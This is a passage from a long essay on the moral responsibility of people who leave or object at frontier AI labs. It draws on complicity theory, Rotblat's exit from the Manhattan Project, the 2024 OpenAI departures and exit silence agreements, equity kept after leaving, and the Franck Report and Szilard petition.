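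If discharge means countering what one has already contributed, resignation alone does little. It may slow the lab down if the employee had skills that nobody else has, and it may deprive the lab of her reputation's support if people learn why she left, but the code she wrote and the people she hired remain. The German penal code, which Krebs compares with English law, has a more forgiving rule for someone who can't undo her help. A participant escapes liability for the attempt if she makes a "voluntary and earnest effort" to prevent the crime and others then commit it independently of her earlier contribution.

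### Where the comparison with crime breaks down

A lookout who changes his mind about a theft can warn the police, who can stop it. But lab work is mostly lawful, so an engineer who thinks a training run is too dangerous may find that no official has the power to halt it, however early she gives the warning. If the law counted only warnings that allowed the authorities to prevent the harm, she could fail its test through no fault of her own.

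The Code also defines an accomplice as someone who acts with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. Few people at a lab have that purpose, so few would count as accomplices. Lawyers designed the withdrawal rules for people who had willingly joined a crime. The rules may be too demanding for a half-hearted participant in a lawful business, although the English principle of proportion would make them less so.

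The uncertainty of the harm also affects when an employee can withdraw. Formella could have withdrawn at any time before the theft, and afterwards everyone could tell whether it had taken place. If the principal wrong is imposing the risk, the lab may complete it each time it trains or releases a dangerous model. An employee who resigns in October can withdraw from the training run planned for January but not from the one that finished in August, because, as Krebs notes, repentance after the crime does not count as withdrawal. If the only wrong is the catastrophe itself, she still has time to withdraw, but nobody knows how much.

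Even a successful withdrawal does not undo earlier wrongdoing. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), a member of a Washington drug ring who had spent the last six years of the alleged conspiracy in prison argued that his membership had lapsed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected his appeal and held that "passive nonparticipation" is not enough to withdraw. It added that a member who does withdraw escapes liability for what the others do afterwards, but remains guilty of having conspired. Conspiracy is a crime of agreement and a job contract is not, but the distinction between responsibility before and after withdrawal carries over well. Krebs suggests treating withdrawal as a reason not to punish someone, while still judging that she did wrong.

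So if discharge means meeting the duties that past contribution creates, resigning does not achieve it, just as it did not for the chemist. Leaving can make those duties harder to meet, because the chemist loses access to the plant's records and to the meetings where managers decide what to release. It can also make them easier to meet if she was afraid to speak while the plant paid her salary.

### Why nobody can fully leave a global risk

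In most of Hirschman's 1970 book, a person who leaves a bad firm or club stops suffering from it. He then considered public goods and public evils, which affect people whether or not they belong to the organisation that produces them. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. An official who resigns over a disastrous foreign policy remains a citizen of the country that pursues it. Hirschman wrote that "he can stop being producer, but cannot stop being consumer".

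An official who resigns over a policy hasn't solved his problem the way a customer does by switching to a better brand of toothpaste. The customer can forget the old brand, but the official still has reason to care about the policy after he leaves, and to worry that it will get worse without him. Hirschman concluded that the official's real choice is between arguing from inside and from outside. Leaving makes sense as the start of a fight against the policy, if he can fight it better as an outsider.

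Extinction fits the first half of this argument better than any of Hirschman's examples. The parents could move to another town and the official could emigrate, but a researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone has nowhere to go. The second half is weaker. If years of campaigning lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, that would save 8 lives in expectation, given 8 billion people alive, and many people would think that worth a career. But the campaigner's own chance of survival would improve by only one in a billion, so if she cared only about herself, she would leave the campaigning to somebody else.

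Sharing the danger explains why a former employee would care about the outcome, but not why she in particular should act, since everyone else shares it too. She differs from most people because she helped create the risk and knows more about it. Those facts may give her a duty to warn, but that duty does not follow from Hirschman's argument.

The official is also opposing a single government's policy, which ends if he wins. But the risk that worries AI researchers comes from several labs, so a campaign that only weakened one of them might drive its customers and staff to the others. A former employee who wants to reduce the total danger would do better to argue for rules that bind all the labs.

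### Joseph Rotblat's quiet departure

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, in December 1944. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not develop the bomb. Rotblat publicly explained his reasons in the essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), "for the first time" according to its subtitle. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes a long extract as *Rotblat Account*.

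Rotblat had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb, and thought that an Allied one would deter him from using it. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, but he stayed. In a passage that the biography *Joseph Rotblat* reprints, he recalled that he was very unhappy about the work but could not rule out a German shortcut to a bomb. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up on building one, he asked to leave.

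His justification had expired long before. According to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the Germans had practically abandoned their project as early as 1942. Rotblat could not have known this when he came to Los Alamos, so it is hard to blame him for the delay. But an employee who works at a lab only because a rival might otherwise develop the technology first should keep checking what the rival is doing.

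When Rotblat asked to go, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that agents had invented the incriminating conversations. But he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anybody. Before he sailed on Christmas Eve, Rotblat and James Chadwick, his senior British colleague, agreed to explain his departure by saying that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

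Rotblat's exit conveyed almost nothing about his objection, because the cover story was that he missed his wife. He knew of other scientists who had joined mainly because of Germany. Some told him that they wanted to see whether the theory worked before they debated the bomb's use. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. If they had known why he resigned, they might have reconsidered. It might also have changed nothing, since he thought that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. The project continued at full speed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

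Like Formella, Rotblat withdrew without telling the people he had been helping. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024), a paper in Philosophical Studies, starts from the common judgement that people who know of wrongdoing in their organisation and stay silent can be complicit in it. Formella could easily have shouted up the stairs, whereas Rotblat was a foreigner in wartime who was under orders not to talk and had recently been accused of spying. That seems a strong excuse for his silence in 1944. It is a weaker excuse for keeping his reasons to himself for decades after the war, although by then he was speaking constantly about the danger of nuclear weapons.

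Rotblat changed his field as well as his employer. He had concluded that even pure research soon finds applications, and he wanted to choose how his own work was used, so he spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of nuclear physics. He also helped set up Britain's Atomic Scientists Association and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained nuclear energy to the public. His work with Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, where he met former colleagues from the Manhattan Project who were worried about what they had helped start. He and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

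None of this could undo his contribution to the bombs of 1945. It may have reduced the danger from later weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, which he had heard about at Los Alamos, but nobody can say by how much. His campaigning is a clearer example of meeting a duty that past work creates, since he used what he knew to inform people who had to live with the result. He did not claim that it made up for his work on the bomb. Forty years later, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

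### Leaving when it changes nothing

Even if Rotblat's resignation did not slow the bomb, he may have had a good reason to resign. The usual reasons for protesting against an injustice include ending it, preventing another and touching somebody's conscience. In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Hill argues that protest can be worthwhile even when the protester has no reasonable hope of achieving any of these and may suffer for speaking up, because it dissociates her from the wrongdoers. He thinks it matters what she stands for, and with whom, as well as what she brings about.

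Suppose a member resigns from a golf club that refuses to admit Jews, knowing that the committee will fill her place within a week and the rule will not change. Few people would call her resignation pointless. By staying, she would have remained one of the people in whose name the club turned others away. An AI researcher who thinks her lab is risking everyone's lives might resign for the same reason, even if she expects the lab to replace her quickly.

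The usual reply is that this is moral self-concern. The people at risk need the risk to fall, and it makes no difference to them whether one researcher is blameless. If she spends her effort on not being the kind of person who works at such a place, she seems to be treating a danger to billions of people as a question about herself.

The strength of this objection depends on how her resignation affects others. If her staying would not have made anyone safer, her leaving makes nobody worse off, and it would be odd to call her selfish for giving up a large salary. The golfer need not be acting for herself either, since she may be thinking of the people the club insults. But suppose the alignment researcher has good evidence that her work is preventing serious accidents and that nobody else at the lab could do it. If she leaves anyway to keep her conscience clear, she exposes other people to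 more risk for her own sake, and the objection seems right.

Dissociation also has limits that Hill's argument doesn't remove. It can end a person's share in the lab's purpose, but the lab will still run her code. Dissociation normally has to be visible to work as a protest. The golfer who tells the committee she is leaving because she is moving house has dissociated herself from the club, but the people it excludes cannot know that anyone objected.

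## The 2024 OpenAI departures, the silence agreements and the shares

Before May 2024, most people who left OpenAI gave no public reason. Some probably had no complaint. Others had signed a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company, and had agreed to keep it secret, so outsiders could not tell the two groups apart.

### Four departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence in the company to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned in mid-May. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. John Schulman, who co-founded the company with Sutskever and others,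 left in August.

| | Left OpenAI | Public criticism on leaving | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Yes, and refused to promise silence | Independent work on AI risk |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | None | Safe Superintelligence, a new company he co-founded |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Yes, in detail | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | None | Anthropic |

As a board member, Sutskever took part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, then publicly regretted it and backed Altman's return. When he resigned, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and get back to hands-on technical work, not because of a lack of support at OpenAI.

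Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned. A few days later he explained that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted his complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been short of computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent. Unlike most exits as Hirschman saw them, Leike's came with an explanation specific enough for managers to act on and for journalists to check.

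OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team within days. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that the departures were a warning. He reasoned that someone who thinks alignment is the most important problem would want to work where the best models and the most resources are, which at the time was arguably OpenAI. People who gave this up, he argued, must have concluded that the company no longer supported the work. He considered whether their research had become unnecessary, but thought that in that case Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious jobs making models more capable.

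That is a good reply to anyone who thinks they left because OpenAI no longer needed them. But the argument also assumes that they gave up their best chance to do safety research, and six days after Salib's essay appeared, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue that work. His move is evidence that he thought Anthropic was a better place for it, which is less alarming than Salib's conclusion. Kokotajlo's departure is stronger evidence of alarm, since he did not move to a rival and expected to lose a great deal of money.

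Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named eight who had left since the spring or earlier, including Schulman. Kokotajlo had left four months before making the estimate, and the total depends on who counts as a safety researcher. He thought people were "individually giving up", though he said he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

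Other senior people left in September, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew (digidai, 2026, *OpenAI 2024-2025*). Their exits are weaker evidence about safety, and Murati went on to found another AI company.

Kokotajlo described safety-minded staff as increasingly marginalised, and spoke of a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. Each departure may have made this worse for those who stayed, because they lost an ally. Kokotajlo did not regret joining, and thought he had probably made a positive difference. But he regretted staying so long, because he had started to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023.

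### Does moving to a rival end a contribution?

Leike and Schulman both helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. The technique makes models better at following instructions and made ChatGPT possible. OpenAI kept the technique when they left. They then began contributing to Anthropic's models, so the move did not reduce the number of labs that benefited from their work.

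Whether that matters depends on what OpenAI was doing wrong. If it was wrong to press ahead while neglecting safety research, then someone who moves to a lab that funds the research properly has stopped contributing to the wrong. If the race itself is wrong, they still contribute to it at the new lab, as Coxon did after a later move.

Moving to another lab can still greatly change the effect of a researcher's work. Suppose her work adds 3 units of risk a year by making models more useful, and removes 2 by making them easier to control. She moves to a lab with more computing power for safety, where her work still adds 3 but removes 5. Her net effect goes from adding 1 unit a year to removing 2. Lepora and Goodin would probably say she is still complicit in the 3 units she adds, but now has a much better justification.

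The sum leaves out her effect on the race. If OpenAI is six months ahead of a rival and she helps the rival gain a month, OpenAI can delay a release by only five months without losing its lead. That might make both labs less careful, even if her own work is excellent. But a safety researcher's threat to leave is more credible when moving is easy. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and it probably depends on how close the labs are and how many researchers are willing to move.

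Sutskever's company became another competitor, though an unusual one, since it announced that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. This removes the pressure to release products early, but someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely will still object to the goal. Of the four, only Kokotajlo stopped helping to build frontier models.

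People who move to a rival can still criticise their former employer. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a researcher on Goldman's list who had moved to Anthropic, supported a brief by former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that in his declaration he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about what he knew of company practices. A reader may discount the accusation because Markov works for a competitor, but he was in a position to know what Altman had told the staff.

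### What leavers had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the agreements on 17 May. Five days later, a second report in Vox drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Together they show how the process worked:

1. OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, in the form of units that vested over time. Staff assumed that vested units belonged to them, as salary already in the bank would.
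2. When employees left, they received a letter telling them to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days if they wanted to keep those units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days.
3. A release of claims normally means a promise not to sue. This one also committed the signer never to criticise OpenAI, for life, and never to reveal that the agreement existed.
4. In return, the signer got only the vested units they had already earned.
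5. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives resisted. One wrote that not signing "could impact your equity" and that this was true for everyone.

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different papers, which stated that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. In a tender offer, a private company lets people sell their shares. OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so he might have had no other way to sell. He would have kept his units but been unable to sell them, possibly for years, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

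Most departing employees signed the silence agreements. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. A California employment lawyer called the threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual", in a comment that Business Insider repeated.

Companies often ask departing employees to keep information confidential, and a frontier lab has good reasons to do so. A former employee who published the details of a training method could help a careless rival or a foreign government. But a duty to protect technical secrets would have been enough to address that risk. The non-disparagement clause also covered opinions that would not help a competitor build anything, such as Leike's view that OpenAI had its priorities wrong.

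### OpenAI's account

After Piper's initial report, OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked about this, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

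The leaked documents make the claim of ignorance harder to accept. On 10 April 2023, Altman signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. The papers allowed the company to cancel a leaver's vested units if the leaver did not return a general release within 60 days, and to decide who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon's name was on a letter that set out the 60-day rule. Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman did know. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them, so the signatures do not prove that he knew. But Lepora and Goodin count culpable ignorance towards responsibility, and a chief executive ought to know if a document he signs allows the company to cancel his staff's pay.

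Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause was "mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed a majority of past employees. According to NBC Los Angeles, the memo also said that OpenAI would not enforce any agreement not to recruit its staff.

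According to OpenAI, nobody, including Kokotajlo, ever lost vested equity. Piper had written that he "had to surrender" his, which was what he believed when he refused to sign. No later report in the Vox investigation contradicts OpenAI on this. But if nearly everyone who leaves a company signs, it has little reason to cancel anyone's equity, so never having done so would not show that the threat was empty. When Vox published, OpenAI had not promised to let everyone sell in tender offers regardless of what they had signed or said. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

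In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any government reward for reporting wrongdoing. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. If the allegations were right, a departing employee who avoided the press and spoke only to a regulator would also have had reason to fear the contract.

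Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that they had been standard in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, though never tied to vested equity. He said the company had started removing them in June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. That October, Anthropic committed that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself. It added this commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, which it can revise.

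Much less is publicly known about exit terms at other labs. That is not very reassuring, because OpenAI's provision existed for about five years before any outsider wrote about it.

### Whether promised silence is a new contribution

Someone who promises silence when leaving a lab gives it an assurance that someone who simply says nothing does not. The managers can launch a product or testify to a legislature knowing that a person who understands the product's weaknesses will not contradict them. Like Formella's promise to keep watch, the promise keeps helping after the person has left, but the lab can also enforce it.

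The promise of silence helps a lab most when outsiders don't know about it. Suppose the public thinks a lab is equally likely to be careless or careful, and expects 30 percent of those who leave a careless lab to criticise it, compared with 5 percent of those who leave a careful one. Ten people then leave independently and none criticises the lab. The public should now put the chance that it is careless at about 5 percent, because ten silent departures from a careless lab would be unlikely. But if all ten had signed a secret agreement not to criticise the lab, they would have been silent whatever it was like. The chance should then stay at 50 percent, but the public can't know that.

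The numbers are invented, but they suggest that keeping the agreements secret did more damage than the silence they required. A former employee who could say "I signed an agreement and can't comment" would not mislead anybody, but OpenAI's terms forbade saying even that.

Each signature also helped protect the clause. People who had signed could not discuss it, so when OpenAI told the next departing employee that everyone signed, that employee had no easy way to find out whether anybody had objected. Kokotajlo's refusal helped other former employees mainly because he could say in public what he had turned down. Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI had withdrawn the clause.

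How much blame the signers deserve is a separate question. Someone who was going to keep quiet anyway probably changed little by promising to, which would matter more to Gardner than to Kutz. Hardly anyone signed to help OpenAI mislead the public, and with a seven-day deadline and no lawyer, few can have realised how the whole arrangement worked. For most, signing seems a much smaller contribution than the years of work before it. It would be a larger one for a senior safety researcher whose silence might reassure a regulator.

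### Whether the promise binds

A removal firm drives a family's furniture to their new house and refuses to unload it until they promise never to give the firm a bad review. They promise, and the firm unloads. Few people would think the family had done wrong if they later wrote an honest review. The firm offered them only what they already owned, and it got the promise by threatening to keep it.

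OpenAI's agreement looks much like this, because the leavers had already earned the units. If the company had instead offered them an extra $500,000 for their silence, they could have declined and been no worse off, so someone who accepted the money and then broke the promise would have treated the company unfairly.

OpenAI could reply that its employees accepted the terms when they joined, since the rules for their equity required a general release on departure. But someone who agrees to sign a release would expect to give up legal claims, not the right to criticise the company for life. OpenAI could also point out that employees could resist the pressure, as Kokotajlo did. That is a better reply to someone who claims to have had no choice, but it does little to make the promise binding. A threat can be wrong even when its target could resist it, as the family could have done by refusing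 and buying new furniture.

Even a freely given promise has limits when other people are in danger. If the ferry company paid its clerk a bonus to keep quiet about the 900 tickets, she might owe the bonus back if she warned the passengers, but her promise would hardly excuse letting them board without a warning. The company had no right to sell those tickets, so it had no such right to pass on to her, and neither of them could give up the passengers' claim to know. The promise would bind her more strongly on matters that endanger nobody, such as her manager's bad temper. OpenAI's clause did not distinguish between dangers and harmless matters, so a former employee might reasonably keep it about office gossip and break it about a serious danger.

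This question became less pressing for most people in May 2024, when OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement clause. Those who still said nothing could no longer give the clause as their reason, though they might have had others, including confidentiality, unsold shares or having nothing to add. Several former employees, including Kokotajlo, signed the Right to Warn letter that June.

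### Shares kept after leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 without any equity in the company. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that equity began to vest only after six, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still held equity in OpenAI.

On 9 November the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon on stage why he had not given up his shares. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money", said that he liked money, and added that he would donate it if he thought this would change anything. A few days later, after much mockery online, he committed to donating the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name (The Standard, 2026).

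People who call such shares blood money may mean that keeping them helps the company, or that the money comes from a wrong. The first complaint is fairly weak, because Coxon had already done the work and OpenAI gets little from his keeping the shares. Handing them back could even benefit the remaining owners, who are still invested in the AI race. If a company has 1,000 shares and cancels 10 that someone hands back, each of the other 990 is worth about 1 percent more.

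Someone whose savings depend on OpenAI shares still has a reason to oppose a law that would slow the company down, or to delay criticising it until after the next share sale. Reich suggested that Coxon's stake might damage his credibility. It may instead have made his charge against OpenAI more credible, since he attacked a company whose success would make him rich. Shareholders who criticise their company's rivals don't gain credibility in this way.

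The complaint about where the money comes from is harder to answer. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people who innocently gain from an injustice may owe compensation to its victims. He thinks someone who really condemns the injustice should not be content to keep the gains while the victims bear the losses. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), Robert Goodin and Christian Barry ask what people owe simply for having profited from a wrong they neither committed nor colluded in.

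Suppose the chemist's brother inherits shares in her plant and knows nothing about the solvent. His dividends are higher because the plant never paid to dispose of it properly. He played no part in poisoning the wells, but on Butt's view he may owe the villagers something once he finds out. The chemist, who also has shares, would owe them for her gains and also for redesigning the process. Giving away all her dividends would deal with the profit, but she would still be responsible for her work.

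Coxon is in the chemist's position if OpenAI was doing wrong. He worked there on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, and the equity was part of his pay. Donating it would not remove what he added to OpenAI's models, but it could counter some of that contribution if the recipients used the money to reduce the danger. How much it countered would depend on what they achieved, not on how much he gave up.

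It is also unclear who should get the money. The villagers and their wells can be identified, whereas a reckless lab endangers everyone, and the catastrophe has not happened. Goodin argues in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013) that people should give up such gains even when they cannot return them to those who were wronged. Spending the money to make a catastrophe less likely seems the closest available substitute for paying the people at risk.

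Coxon originally objected that a donation would change nothing. He has not disclosed the size of his stake, but $5 million would pay 20 researchers $250,000 each for a year. He told AFP, in an interview The Standard published, that there was not enough time left for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. If so, he could fund political campaigns. His objection holds only if nothing money can buy would help, and in that case it would also be odd for him to spend his time warning people.

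Salary and shares are both pay for the same work, so anyone who gives up their shares faces the awkward question of why they keep their salary. One answer is that the salary had a fixed value when they earned it, while the shares keep gaining from what the lab does next. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024, according to Vox, and reportedly $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Ignoring dilution from new investment, a $1 million stake would have grown to more than $15 million. Someone who quit in protest in 2024 and kept that stake would have made most of the money from the conduct they were protesting.

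That gives them a stronger reason to part with the later $14 million than with the first million. That reason applies less to Coxon, who didn't leave OpenAI until 2026.

A former employee who has debts or expects to fight the company in court might also reasonably keep some of the money. Coxon pledged to keep none of it, but he has not yet had to pay. OpenAI was planning to list on the stock market in 2027. He has not said which organisations will get the money, so none of them can hold him to the pledge.

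## Whether objecting from inside reduces complicity

An employee who stays at a lab she thinks is reckless can tell her managers that they are taking too great a risk. She may then feel less responsible for whatever they do next, since everyone knows she was against it.

Suppose a teacher warns her head teacher that the river is too high for the school's canoe trip. The head decides to go anyway, and the teacher drives the minibus. If a child drowned, most people would blame the head more than the teacher. But few parents would think her warning cleared her of blame, because she drove their children to the river.

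### The argument that dissent ends complicity

The argument that objecting clears an employee has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An employee is complicit in her lab's wrong only if she goes along with it.
2. An employee who objects does not go along with it.
3. So an employee who objects is not complicit.

"Going along" can mean approving of something or helping with it. The teacher helped with a trip she didn't approve of. If going along means approving, the first premise is false on most theories, because people can be complicit in things they disapprove of. If it means helping, the second premise is false for anyone who objects and then runs the training job anyway.

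Kutz was already considering reluctant members in his doctoral dissertation, *Complicity* (1996), which noted that existing accounts of collective responsibility took "whole-hearted commitment" as their model. Under Kutz's principle, an engineer who thinks a training run is a mistake but keeps it going is still accountable, because she intends to do her part in it. Lawson requires only knowing participation, and someone who has written a memo about the danger clearly knows about it. Gardner would say that telling a burglar that burglary is wrong doesn't change the fact of having lent him tools.

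Skerker's *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual* defends a more lenient view, on which members are responsible for a group's act only if they intended to contribute to that act. On this view, a researcher who opposed a release and did no work on it might not be responsible for it, even though she stayed at the lab. An engineer who opposed the release but prepared the model for it probably would be.

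Lepora and Goodin's formula shows how much a change of heart reduces complicity. The hypothetical training engineer scored 0.8 for responsibility, 0.8 for contribution and 0.4 for shared purpose. If she objects sincerely and then goes back to work, her score for shared purpose falls to zero.

| | Blame if badness = 1 | Blame if badness = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and shares the lab's purpose | 0.96 | 6.72 |
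| Objects, and nothing changes | 0.64 | 6.40 |
| Objects, and the lab makes the run half as bad | 0.32 | 3.20 |

Disapproving cuts an employee's blame by a third when the badness of the wrong is 1, but by less than 5 percent when it is 10. Whether anyone acts on her objection matters more as the wrong gets worse.

An objection is also evidence that the objector knew about the danger. After writing her memo, the engineer can't claim, as a colleague who kept quiet can, that the danger never occurred to her. It would be perverse if this made writing the memo a mistake. She already knew about the danger before she wrote it, and Lepora and Goodin count culpable ignorance as well as knowledge, so the colleague gains little if he avoided thinking about the danger.

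Objecting may end complicity for someone whose only fault was silence. The fertility doctor who knows about the dubious treatments and says nothing has acquiesced in her clinic's conduct, even if she never offers them herself. If she challenges the policy, it is hard to see what else she could be blamed for. The same may be true of someone who works on a harmless product at a frontier lab.

### Dennis Thompson on officials who object and carry on

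Governments faced this problem long before AI labs did. So many officials contribute to a policy that each can deny responsibility for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He rejected both of the usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole. Blaming only the person in charge would clear the teacher, but it would also clear a colleague who had urged the head to go. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that blaming only the organisation leaves all its members either equally blameworthy or equally excused.

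*Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988) reviews Thompson's book on political ethics. Thompson holds individuals responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Once someone has helped cause an outcome, how responsible they are can depend on how far they could have done otherwise. Thompson also defends the common view that people who protest and fight a policy are less responsible than those who pushed it. But he thinks responsibility increases with a person's knowledge, resources and access, so a senior objector may be more responsible than a junior supporter.

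It isn't obvious how protest reduces responsibility on Thompson's test, because a protester who carries on is still one of the causes and acts knowingly. Part of the answer may lie in his advice to be precise about what people are responsible for. He says that nobody may have caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but it may be possible to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, if a lab cancels a safety test that the engineer fought to keep and then releases the model, she may share responsibility for building the model but not for cancelling the test.

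Someone can be less responsible without owing less. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, says that we can rank officials by responsibility without implying that each owes a proportionate share of compensation. The teacher may be much less to blame than the head and still owe the child's parents a full account of what happened.

Objecting also doesn't remove responsibility for earlier work. Thompson does not think Abe Beame should really be blamed for the measures he took as mayor of New York to deal with a fiscal crisis he had inherited. But Beame had previously been the city's controller and budget director, and Thompson gives him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis. Likewise, an employee who wrote a lab's release rules in 2024 and objected to them in 2026 would be responsible for having written them.

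People who object but keep doing the work often say that somebody else would have done it anyway. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every possible replacement, so nobody would be responsible. For example, if two teachers could have driven the minibus, neither can excuse herself by saying the other could have driven it.

Civil servants have one defence that lab employees lack. Roberts describes an "ethic of neutrality", under which career officials must carry out their orders or resign if their conscience forbids it. An official who advises against a policy and then implements it can say that elected politicians had the right to decide. Nobody elected the managers of a frontier lab, so an engineer who says "I advised against it, but it was their decision" has to explain why they had the right to make it, given that most of the people at risk have nothing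 to do with the company.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project without telling his colleagues why, but some scientists who stayed objected in writing. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the atomic bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), soon after hearing this, a group at the project's Chicago laboratory set up a committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, to study the question.

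*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) came from a group of seven that included the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the physicist Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, who did most of the writing. They finished it on 11 June and addressed it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They claimed no authority on national or international policy, but they warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, summarises their case as an argument for demonstrating the bomb first instead of using it on an inhabited city.

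Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee met again on 21 June to re-examine its conclusions and decided there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to start work on the bomb, later tried to reach Truman with a petition against using it on Japan. He sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that people widely condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' crimes. He argued that scientists on the project would have far less excuse for silence, presumably because they risked so much less by speaking. He thought the scientists had a greater responsibility because the public did not know about the choice, and he wanted anyone who wished to "go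 on record" to have the chance. *On July 4, 1945* reprints this passage.

Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, on 17 July. Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves, who had long disliked Szilard, held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

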